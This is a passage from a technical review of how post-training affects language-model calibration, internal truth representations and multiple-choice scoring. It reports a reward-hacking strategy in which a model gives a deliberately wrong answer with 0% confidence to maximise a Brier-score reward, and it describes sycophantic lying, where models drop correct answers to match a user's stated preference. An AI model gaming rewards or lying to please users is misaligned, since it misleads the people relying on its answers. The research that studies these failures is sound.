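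The first commenter's position is stronger. As in the forced yes-or-no case, the average reward is a straight line in p, the probability of saying "Yes", so it is highest at 0 or 1 unless the two answers earn the same reward. No reward for a single sampled answer can make p = 0.7 the only best choice, even if the rater cares only about the truth. The second commenter's proposal needs a loss that scores p itself, as the pretraining loss does. The KL penalty depends on p, but it pulls p towards the reference model's probability, which may be wrong.

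Another reader noticed that the tuned GPT-4 was much better calibrated between 10 and 40% than between 60 and 90%, and that the first commenter's account didn't explain this. A model at the optimum would always give the more likely answer, so it would have no options in either range. GPT-4 must have been some way from that optimum, so part of its miscalibration could have another cause.

### Why a written number can differ

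A number that the model writes is also an action, and the policy chooses it because of how it will score. Because this action states a probability, the developer can make the reward depend on that probability in any way. Suppose an answer is 70% likely to be right, and the model receives a reward of 1 − (c − z)² for writing confidence c, where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Writing 100% yields an average reward of 0.70, while writing 70% yields 0.79, the maximum, so the best policy writes "70%" every time. The tokens for "70%" then have a probability of 1, while the number itself matches the credence. Wagner and Abend's case for stated probabilities rests on this possibility.

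Ordinary preference training has no such formula, but raters may still reward a model for stating suitable confidence, for instance by marking down a confident answer that they know is wrong. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) measured calibration in models trained with RLHF, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, using questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). For each model, they compared the conditional probability of its answer with the confidence it stated in writing. The written confidence was typically better calibrated, often cutting the expected calibration error by about half.

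"Typically" and "often" allow for exceptions, and the halving is relative. If the error falls from 0.30 to 0.15, for example, stated confidence is still off by 15 percentage points on average. The first forum commenter expected stated uncertainty to be much worse than probabilities read from the logits. The result doesn't fully settle that prediction, because Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with a tuned model's own probabilities, not with those of its pretrained version.

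### What preference training rewards in a stated number

The first commenter also doubted that written probabilities would be honest, because a learned reward function doesn't make good quantitative trade-offs. Later evidence supports that doubt. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues compared a Llama 3 8B model before and after PPO, and Tülu 2 7B before and after DPO, on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They concluded that RLHF tends to make models state too much confidence in their answers. They traced this to the reward models used for PPO, which are biased towards high confidence scores regardless of the quality of the response.

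Reward models can be biased about confidence expressed in words as well as in numbers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested OpenAssistant's reward model on plain answers and on answers with a phrase that strengthens or weakens the claim. It also reports how much people rely on the same expressions.

| Wording | Share of cases in which people relied on the answer | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
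| Plain | 0.86 | 4.03 |
| Strengthened | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Weakened | 0.10 | −1.86 |

The plain answer scores 5.9 points higher than the weakened one. In KL-regularised training with β = 1, a difference of that size multiplies the odds of the plain wording by about 360, whether or not the model has good reason to hedge. Strengthened answers also score well below plain ones. Even when the same researchers raised the temperature to its maximum, the models produced strengtheners more often than weakeners. A setting that corrects token probabilities may therefore leave the model's stated confidence unchanged.

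Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, consider a model that states a confidence c with its answer and receives one reward if the answer is right and another if it is wrong, both of which can depend on c. Under correctness-only training, these rewards are 1 and 0 for every c. The stated confidence then has no effect on the reward, so any pattern in it is left over from earlier training or is a side effect of this training.

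If the reward is only the Brier score, −(c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model with a 70% chance of being right scores −0.21 on average when it reports its confidence honestly. It can score 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. That confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it no longer indicates how well the model could have answered. With an extra point for a correct answer, the honest attempt averages 0.49, while the deliberately wrong answer still scores 0. Tan and colleagues observed this strategy on some questions in practical datasets when the reward allowed it. They also found that rewards which are highest for honest reports can still push stated confidence up or down, depending on whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more.

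### A few round numbers

Models state only a few different confidence values, even when they are free to state any number. In September 2026, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reported on three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, which each wrote ten responses per mathematics question. Nearly all of the stated confidence values were among a few high ones, and under 5% of responses gave a value below 0.5. The values stated for wrong answers were concentrated in the same way.

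Training Qwen3-8B with a reward that combines correctness and the Brier score reduced its calibration error, but didn't make it better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The training mostly changed how often the model stated each of a few confidence values, until their average was about right. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

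This happens partly because reinforcement learning can only reward numbers the model writes. As in the earlier gradient-ascent example, the average push on a number's logit is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. For example, suppose a model writes either "95%" or "40%" as its confidence in an answer that has a 40% chance of being right. Under the Brier score, the average penalty is 0.54 for "95%" and 0.24 for "40%". If the model writes "40%" one time in ten, the push towards it is about 0.027. If it writes "40%" one time in a thousand, the push is about 0.0003, or 90 times weaker.

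Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, measured how much a model's stated confidence clusters on a few values. Their measure, the effective number of levels, would be 2 for a model that wrote "90%" half the time and "95%" the other half. It was in single digits after training that rewarded only correctness and after two methods that reward calibration. A base model without reinforcement learning showed the same clustering, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause.

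Stated probabilities can also be too extreme at both ends. In *Are language models good at making predictions*, the blogger dynomight (2023) had GPT-4 forecast prediction-market questions. Events it rated 20% likely happened 35 to 40% of the time, and those it rated 80% likely happened 60 to 75% of the time. These questions are harder than trivia because the model couldn't just recall the answers.

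Calibration also depends on the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues asked pretrained models whether their own answers were true and measured the probability of "True". This probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with twenty. If a tuned model's stated confidence were similarly sensitive to the prompt, it would be hard to treat a single stated number as a stable credence.

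The 2023 result compared stated confidence with token probabilities, so the clustering of stated confidence doesn't overturn it, because the same models' token probabilities could be even worse. The tests also used different models and tasks. Tian and colleagues put factual questions to commercial chatbots, while the 2026 clusters come from reasoning models working on mathematics and code. In many newer chat models, asking for a confidence level is plausibly still better than reading the raw answer probability. But a "95%" from one of these 2026 models is weak evidence that its answer has a 95% chance of being right, particularly if it also writes "95%" after most of its wrong answers.

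### Reading confidence from a trained output

Another approach is to train a separate confidence output to predict correctness. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from a pretrained model and recorded what share were right. They then added an output to the network and trained the whole model to predict that share from the question alone. Its predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but on other kinds of task they were often poorly calibrated and mostly too low.

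Fan and colleagues build the output into reinforcement learning. They reserve two tokens, H and L, that have no other use. After the model has written its answer and a short analysis of its confidence, the program looks at the logits of those two tokens and calculates

c = exp(z_H) / (exp(z_H) + exp(z_L)).

The confidence c is computed directly from two logits, without sampling a token, so it can take any value between 0 and 1. The training loss is the squared difference between c and a target based on whether the answer was right, and its gradient acts directly on the two logits. In tests on mathematics and code, this method had the best accuracy and calibration of those compared, and its confidence values spread across the whole range.

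The confidence c is a token probability from the same final layer that produces the answer. Training made the answer's token probabilities follow reward and made c follow correctness. So whether we can read a token probability as an estimate of truth depends on which loss trained that probability, and one tuned model can produce both probabilities that follow reward and probabilities that follow correctness.

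To reduce noise, the target for c mixes the correctness of one response with the success rate of the whole group of responses to the same question, so even the ideal c can differ from the probability that the response is correct. For example, with equal weights and groups of eight, if a response has a 90% chance of being right and the model gets the question right half the time, the ideal c is about 0.73. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixing doesn't guarantee calibration in general. Training an output to predict correctness may also create an estimate that the model didn't have before, so a well-calibrated c doesn't show that the model used such an estimate to choose its answer.

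## Internal representations and output readout after post-training

Token probabilities and stated confidence are outputs of the tuned model, so neither directly shows what the network represents about a question. Researchers can also compare the network's internal states before and after post-training (all training after pretraining). If a model's answers become less informative about the truth, the network may have lost information, or it may have kept the information but changed its readout, the computation that turns internal states into an answer.

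### Probes, patching and stitching

For every token in the prompt, each layer computes a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers. The state at one position can depend on earlier positions but not later ones, and the model computes its answer from the state at the last position. If a prompt gives a text and then asks about it, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text.

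A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and test the probe on new ones. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. A successful probe shows that the states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests whether the model uses it by adding a direction to the hidden states and checking whether the answer changes.

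Probe transfer means fitting a probe on one checkpoint, or saved version of a model, and applying it to another. If the probe still works, the same direction separates the classes in both checkpoints. If it fails, the information may be gone or may lie along a different direction, and fitting a new probe on the second checkpoint can show which.

Activation patching replaces a model's hidden states while it runs. For example, a researcher might run the base model on a prompt, save its layer 16 states at the question's tokens, and insert them into the tuned model as it runs on the same prompt. If the tuned model then answers like the base model, the difference between the two was present in those states. But the states also contain information from lower layers, so patching doesn't show which computation produced the difference.

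Model stitching joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, which works because both started from the same pretrained weights. It shows which layers' weights are enough to transfer a difference in behaviour to the other model.

### A shared truth direction

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each prompt contained four labelled statements and a new one for the model to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". They computed a truth direction by subtracting the average hidden state at the last position for false statements from the average for true ones. They then tested this direction as a probe on a kind of statement they had not used to compute it. The table gives the probe's accuracy for Llama in per cent.

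| Statements about | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| General facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The base model's direction also steered the Instruct model about as well as the Instruct model's own direction did. It produced 66 to 90% of the largest possible change in the gap between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE", compared with 62 to 88% for the Instruct model's own. Results for Mistral were similar.

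Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction, unlike the truth direction, transferred poorly from the base model to the Instruct model. When they added the Instruct model's own refusal direction to its hidden states, the model refused every harmless request. When they added the base model's refusal direction instead, it refused only 8%. We would expect this difference between truth and refusal if post-training mainly changed what the model does and left its representation of truth alone.

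However, Du and colleagues measured the truth direction at the last position, where the model is about to write "TRUE" or "FALSE", so it may partly reflect which word comes next as well as whether the statement is true. Patching factual states from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, but patching them from the tuned model into the base model often failed, which also suggests some change in the representations. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and develops new ones.

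Du and colleagues also looked for the source of the change in confidence. Entropy neurons are units in the last layer that scale the logits up or down with little effect on the order of the tokens, much as temperature does. A change in these neurons could explain why raising the temperature sometimes repairs a tuned model's calibration. But the base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. They compared the neurons' weights, so earlier layers could still activate the same neurons more or less strongly after tuning.

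### When answers ignore what probes can find

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether models' answers use the information that probes find. He showed German texts to six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and to their tuned versions, and asked whether a human or an AI had written each text. The texts were students' chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts. The students had never published their messages, so no model could have memorised them.

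A model's score for a text was its log-odds for answering "AI" rather than "human". Laubrock used d′ to measure how well the scores separated AI texts from human texts. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a d′ of 1 means a random AI text scores higher than a random human text 76% of the time. A negative d′ means human texts tend to score higher than AI texts. Because d′ depends only on the order of the scores, a general bias towards one answer doesn't affect it.

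Probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on the chat messages, 2.66 on the newspaper articles and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. The models' own answers often had a d′ near or below 0. Tuned Qwen3 8B, for example, had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper articles. With the same prompt for both versions, post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). Across three prompt wordings, the average drop was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop with all three.

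A classifier based only on word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages, better than the typical probe, so the probes' success here doesn't require sophisticated knowledge inside the network. The information was present in the texts, but the models' answers didn't reflect it.

Post-training improved the answers on another task, in which Laubrock asked models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes fitted on negated statements were perfect in all six base models, but several of these models answered poorly. The table shows d′ for the answers of the two models in which Laubrock traced the changes to a training stage. The highest possible d′ for the negated statements is 4.54.

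| Task | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship of textbook summaries | OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| Authorship of textbook summaries | Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Truth of negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Truth of negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

In both models, the large changes came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training or reinforcement learning, so they can't be evidence that reward changes the readout. The authorship results barely moved in the later stages, which included reinforcement learning, but there is no sign that this training rewarded judgements of authorship. OLMo 3, a third model with checkpoints for each stage, showed the same pattern except in its Instruct version on the chat messages, where the decline came with DPO.

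Truth probes can mislead on negated statements. Laubrock fitted a probe on plain statements about cities and applied it to negated ones. In both base models, it tended to score false negated statements above true ones (d′ of −1.28 and −1.43). The probe apparently detected whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". After supervised fine-tuning, a probe fitted in the same way tended to score the true negated statements higher.

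### Where fine-tuning changed the readout

Patching showed that by the middle of the network, the difference between the base and fine-tuned Apertus models was in the positions after the text. At layer 16 of 32, Laubrock inserted the fine-tuned model's states for a textbook summary into the base model, and d′ stayed at 0.43. Inserting the fine-tuned model's states for the question and answer cue instead lowered d′ to −0.42. Inserting the base model's states for the question and answer cue into the fine-tuned model raised its d′ from −0.04 to 0.41.

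In lower layers, the representation of the text sometimes also mattered. In Apertus, the text's states accounted for 22 to 46% of the difference in authorship judgements at layers 2 to 12. In OLMo 2, the fine-tuned model's states for a negated statement accounted for 82% of the improvement at layer 12. The base model's upper layers could already use these states correctly, so here fine-tuning had changed the representation of the statement itself.

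In the authorship stitching test, joining the first 8 layers of the fine-tuned Apertus model to the base model's upper layers gave a d′ of −0.50. The fine-tuned early weights are therefore enough to remove the base model's ability. But the stitched model did worse than either original, so stitching can introduce faults of its own, and the early weights may not remove the ability in the same way in the intact fine-tuned model.

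Laubrock then tested whether training data could set the direction of the readout. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 authorship judgements of news texts, with either correct or random labels.

| Test texts | d′ with random labels | d′ with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | −0.21 | −0.58 |

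Probe results at the positions of the text hardly changed after post-training, so the model had mainly learned a new readout of its internal states. This readout improved its judgements of texts that resembled the news but worsened its judgements of chat messages, where different features mark AI writing. Its answers to individual chat messages had a correlation of 0.68 with the output of a probe fitted on news in the original base model. Training on correct labels can therefore teach a model a readout that fails on other kinds of text.

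### Log-odds and stated base rates

Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts an AI had written. Under Bayes' rule, raising this share from 20% to 80% raises the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16 = 2.77 for every text, whatever its style suggests. If a model's log-odds represented its credences, they should rise by about this much.

In the base models they rose by 0.18 to 1.40, and by nearly the same amount for every text. In five of the six tuned models they rose by 3.67 to 10.93, and the amount varied widely between texts. In the sixth, OLMo 3 Think, they rose by 1.21. Neither group responded to the base rate as a well-behaved credence would, although the shifts in the base models may be smaller partly because those models put little probability on the two answers.

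A reward-maximising policy would also react too strongly and unevenly. In the earlier yes-or-no example with β = 0.1, its log-odds are 10(2p − 1), where p is the chance of being right. If a text's style gives no evidence about its author, raising the base rate raises p from 0.20 to 0.80 and the log-odds by 12. If the style is 16 times as likely when an AI wrote the text, the same increase in the base rate raises p from 0.80 to 0.985 and the log-odds by only 3.7.

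The resemblance is weak evidence, because Laubrock ran this test only on base and final models, so the change could have come from supervised fine-tuning. Part of the change is also one of scale, since tuned models gave more extreme log-odds overall. Measured against the spread of log-odds across texts, the shift was 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations in base models and 2.0 to 5.3 in tuned ones. The shift also depended on wording. In tuned Gemma 3 4B, the shift in log-odds fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence gave the human share first.

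### Sycophancy and the geometry of truth

Post-training may change some representations of truthfulness despite a shared direction for plain factual statements. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared several kinds of truth with sycophantic lying. They asked a model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a response as a sycophantic lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's.

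Probes fitted on other kinds of truth, such as empirical and logical truth, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, where 0.5 is chance. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59. Post-training moved the representation of sycophantic lying further from that of other falsehoods.

The chat models still contained the information. In the 70B chat model, a probe fitted on sycophantic lies detected new ones almost perfectly, and a single probe fitted on all the kinds of truth and lying together worked well on each kind. A developer who used only a factual truth probe would miss most of this information and might wrongly conclude that the model had come to believe the user.

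This is compatible with the results of Du and colleagues, who tested simple statements and didn't put the truth in conflict with a user's opinion. Ying and colleagues suggest the change in geometry may help explain why tuned models are more sycophantic. However, they compared base models with fully tuned ones, so their result doesn't show which training stage was responsible.

They also found that a direction can predict truth without controlling the answer. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers, but steering along the direction common to all kinds slightly lowered performance. The model may therefore not use the common direction when it answers, even though that direction might look like the best candidate for a general belief.

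### What calibration training changes

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, studied a single stage of reinforcement learning. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been post-trained, and used GRPO to train it to state its confidence after each answer. The reward was the Brier score with an extra point for a correct answer.

Training cut the expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. To see what had changed, Guo and colleagues used a logit lens, which applies the network's final logit calculation to hidden states from earlier layers. Before training, the hidden states at the confidence number decoded to high values for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late-layer states decoded to low values for many of the wrong answers.

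Guo and colleagues also compared how the hidden states for different examples were arranged relative to one another. Where the model gives its confidence number, the arrangement was almost the same before and after training in every layer. They conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had and changed how late layers turned it into a number. When they instead trained the model to flag uncertain steps during its reasoning, the arrangement in late layers changed considerably.

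The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, gives its maximum score even if training has rotated all the hidden states together. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe fitted before training would still work afterwards. Laubrock adds that the standard version is biased towards high values when there are few examples and many dimensions.

The reward also favoured honest confidence, so the experiment shows how reinforcement learning can improve the readout of uncertainty. It doesn't show what happens to the same signal when the reward is for correctness alone or for pleasing raters.

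### From a truth probe to a credence

Even a probe that reliably separates true statements from false ones doesn't yet measure how confident the model is.

One problem is that accuracy, AUROC and d′ don't depend on the scale of a probe's weights. A probe turns its weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, and multiplying all the weights by 3 changes an output of 0.73 to 0.95. Every statement stays on the same side of 0.5 and in the same order, so these scores stay the same and can't show which of the two numbers, if either, is the model's credence.

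A researcher could fix the scale with labelled data and get a calibrated estimate of the truth from the model's hidden states, but the calibration would come from the labels. The researcher could calibrate the word-frequency classifier in the same way, although nobody would say that word counts have credences.

Testing probes on claims about which the model should be uncertain would give better evidence. A credence probe's output should rise by 2.77 in log-odds when the base rate rises from 20% to 80%, and should shift by a suitable amount when the prompt adds other evidence. It should not change when only the rewards for each answer change. Steering the model along the probe's direction should also affect its decisions as a change in confidence would.

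Researchers could isolate the effect of reinforcement learning by fitting and calibrating such a probe just before that stage, then applying it unchanged to two copies of the model trained with different rewards. If the copies gave different answer probabilities but the probe's readings agreed and stayed calibrated, the rewards would have changed the readout and left the estimate of truth intact. If the probe failed, fitting a new one on each copy would show whether the information had been encoded differently or lost.

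## Log-likelihood scoring of chat models on multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice test is an easier way than a probe to measure a model's knowledge. In log-likelihood scoring, the tester computes the log-probability of each option as a continuation of the question and takes the highest-scoring option as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to write one. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that this suited pretrained models because they follow instructions poorly, which makes their written replies hard to interpret. Many testers now use the same method on chat models, whose log-probabilities also include whatever tuning added.

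### Four ways to score an option

In the simplest version, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the tester compares only the log-probabilities of the four letters as the next token. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a test of knowledge about Arabic and Islamic culture, scores letters so that option length can't affect the result.

A tester can instead score the full text of each option. This favours short options, so many testers divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) does this with the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used testing program.

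Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, proposed a correction for how probable an option is whatever the question. If x is the question, y an option and x₀ a neutral prompt, the corrected score is

log P(y|x) − log P(y|x₀).

Holtzman and colleagues give the example "The bar closed because", with the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The second is right, since bars usually close at fixed times. GPT-3 gave it a log-probability of about −16, lower than that of "it was crowded". The other numbers in this table are invented, but they lead to the same choices that their paper reports for the uncorrected and corrected scores.

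| | "it was crowded." | "it was 3 AM." | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability after "The bar closed because" | −14 | −16 | Crowded |
| Same, divided by number of tokens (4 and 5) | −3.5 | −3.2 | 3 AM |
| Log-probability after "because" alone | −15 | −21 | |
| First row minus third row | 1 | 5 | 3 AM |

The corrected score is a log-ratio, like the implicit reward in DPO, but it compares a single model's probabilities for an answer under two prompts, whereas DPO compares two models given the same prompt.

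### Competition between wordings

Holtzman and colleagues argue that uncorrected scores are misleading because different wordings of the same answer split the probability. GPT-3 scores "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scores "Canada" higher if the tester writes "U.S. of A." instead of "USA". In the bar example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" lowers the log-probability from about −16 to −20, which divides the probability by about 55 although the meaning hardly changes.

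The choice of score can matter a great deal. This table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model in per cent.

| Test | Full text | Divided by length | Corrected for prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |

The model is the same in every column, so the 25-point gap on OpenBookQA comes entirely from the scoring. The corrected score was best or tied for best on most of the datasets tested, but no score was best on all of them.

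To remove the competition, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the items in a test of cause and effect, so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each of two openings. All three scores then gave the same accuracy, but they had to, because the corrections are the same for both options when the scored sentence is the same. A better test is whether reversing the items made the uncorrected score more accurate. Its accuracy rose for four of the eight model sizes, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest. The reversed sentences may also have been less natural, so this is only weak evidence that competition explains the whole gap.

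### What tuning adds to the score

By the advantage identity, the gap between options i and j after tuning is

log π(i) − log π(j) = log π_ref(i) − log π_ref(j) + (Q(i) − Q(j))/β.

The soft value V has cancelled because it is the same for every option. The table applies this to letter scoring.

| Effect of tuning | Term in the advantage | Does it cancel between letters? |
|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge of the answer | Higher Q for the right option | No, and the test is meant to measure it |
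| Preferred openings and formats, such as "Sure" | Higher V, which lowers every letter's advantage equally | Yes, unless a letter can also start a sentence |
| Refusing or hedging in a separate reply | Higher V | Yes |
| Avoiding a sensitive option, or favouring a cautious one | Different Q for that option | No |
| Letter bias | Different Q for each letter | No, but rotating the options can remove it |
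| Adding the chat template | A different state, with its own reference probabilities and advantages | Only the part that is equal for all letters |
| A sharper distribution | A multiple of the reference log-probability, plus a constant | No, but the order stays the same |

Even a small term can change which answer scores highest if it doesn't cancel when the options are compared. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer, C, twice the probability of A. At β = 0.1, an extra advantage of 0.1 for the letter A adds 1 to its log-odds over C, making A 1.36 times as probable as C. If tuning instead moves 99.9% of the probability to "Sure" and reduces every letter's probability by the same factor, C stays twice as probable as A.

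Full-text scores include a term for each option that depends on its wording, length and tone, and these terms don't cancel when the options are compared. Sharpening can also change the ranking of full-text options, because it renormalises the probabilities at every token and the normalising constant depends on the text so far.

These terms describe changes in log-probability. Any softmax policy is optimal for some reward, so a positive term for the letter A doesn't mean that a rater ever rewarded it.

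### Letter bias

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on questions from MMLU and two other benchmarks. The pretrained LLaMA 30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the options in their original order, 68.2% when the right answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. Scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model, ranged from 60.9% when the right answer was always D to 74.2% when it was always C.

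The bias could come from the letter or from the option's position in the list. Shuffling the letters, so that B might label the last option, barely reduced the bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but removing the letters nearly eliminated it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the letters are a main cause, while the effect of position varies between models.

Zheng and colleagues assume that the observed probability is proportional to a prior for the letter times a "true belief" about the option's content. Taking logs turns this product into a sum. If we rotate the options so that each appears once under every letter, then average the log-probabilities, the letters contribute equally to every option's score. Zheng and colleagues average the probabilities instead, which removes the bias less exactly. They also propose a method that needs less computation, which estimates the letter prior on 5% of the questions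 and divides the observed probabilities on the rest by it. Across the 20 models, this method raised MMLU accuracy by 1.2 points on average, compared with 4.9 for rotating the options on every question.

In a tuned model, the remaining term can include the effects of preference training, so it shouldn't be called a belief. If that training favours reassuring answers, it raises a reassuring option's score by the same amount under every letter, and rotation doesn't remove the increase.

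Rotation also changes how much tuning seems to help. The table shows results for Llama 2 on MMLU. An option's recall is the model's accuracy on questions where that letter is the correct answer, and a larger spread in recall across options means a stronger bias.

| Size | Spread of recalls, base → chat | Accuracy, base → chat | Accuracy with rotation, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 23.0 → 13.5 | 35.8 → 45.8 | 46.6 → 49.3 |
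| 13B | 7.5 → 14.3 | 50.8 → 52.1 | 54.7 → 55.4 |
| 70B | 4.1 → 12.8 | 64.0 → 59.4 | 66.6 → 62.1 |

The smallest chat model scores 10 points higher than its base model on the standard test but only 2.7 points higher after rotation. Most of its apparent gain in knowledge came from reduced letter bias. In the two larger models, tuning increased the bias.

The way text is split into tokens also affects letter scores. "Answer: D" can end with a token for "D" alone or a token for the space and "D" together. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that this choice changed accuracy by up to 11% and changed the top model on MMLU from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B.

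### When the letter and the written answer disagree

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable letter at the start of a reply with the answer that six chat models wrote. On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two differed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B Chat and 13.3% for the 70B version. On MMLU, they differed on 51.4% of questions for the 7B model, which scored 34.9% by most probable letter and 41.0% by written answer. For Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, they differed on 10.2% of MMLU questions, and the corresponding scores were 53.2% and 53.6%.

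Refusals explain only part of the mismatch between first-token choices and written answers. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so its written accuracy on them was zero, but the first-token method still recorded a letter for each. An example in the prompt could also shift the first-token choices. When Wang and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B Chat a sample reply ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time, while the written answers were more evenly spread.

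Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, distinguish two causes of such mismatches. The reply may start with a token that isn't an option, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with an option letter that isn't meant as the answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". They address both by starting the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and scoring the option letters after that. This raised the MMLU score of Gemma 2 9B from 33.9% to 72.1% and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 63.1% to 68.4%. Qwen 2 7B, at 68.9%, gained only 0.2 points.

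If tuning had only moved probability from the answer letters to other openings, starting the reply for Gemma should not have changed the letters' ranking so much. The ranking at the original position must have depended on something besides Gemma's best answer, possibly because training rarely samples very improbable tokens and so does little to keep them in a sensible order.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a ranking among very improbable tokens may or may not remain informative. The paper tested three Qwen3 models with lm-polygraph, a library that estimates confidence by asking a model whether its answer is true and reading the log-probability of "True". On MMLU, "True" and "False" typically had a combined probability of about one in eight billion or less, because the models were about to write something else. The log-probability of "True" predicted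 correctness no better than chance. Comparing "True" with "False" at the same position gave an AUROC of 0.660 on MMLU and 0.860 on trivia questions, as we would expect if most of the reduction in log-probability was common to both tokens and cancelled.

In their other test, the prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. The models usually started by answering the quoted question. Comparing the probabilities of only the permitted numbers gave forecasts at chance level (AUROC 0.493), but starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUROC to 0.615. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the options' first tokens. A low total warns that the ranking may be unreliable, but only a comparison with the right answers can show whether it is still informative.

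### The case for keeping log-likelihoods

Log-likelihood scoring could still measure a chat model's knowledge if tuning changes the gaps between the options' log-probabilities but mostly keeps the options in the same order. *Mind the Gap* provides some evidence for this. The table gives MMLU results with the space and letter as one token, and calibration error in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Calibration error, base → tuned |
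|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.95 → 57.77 | 1.74 → 20.36 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.28 → 60.05 | 0.51 → 11.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.93 → 68.73 | 0.50 → 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.64 → 82.60 | 1.16 → 4.87 |

Accuracy held steady or rose in all four models, while calibration got worse, as it did in the GPT-4 plots. But similar accuracy doesn't prove that a model gives the same answers. In the mismatch experiment, two methods disagreed on half the questions, yet their accuracy differed by only 6 points.

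Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argue for using probabilities directly. They tested three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on predicting words, judging plausibility and recognising grammatical sentences. For each of 395 plausibility items, they compared the probabilities of two words in the same context, such as "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the", then asked the models which word was more likely to come next. Comparing probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking, and the two methods agreed less as the question moved further from simple word prediction.

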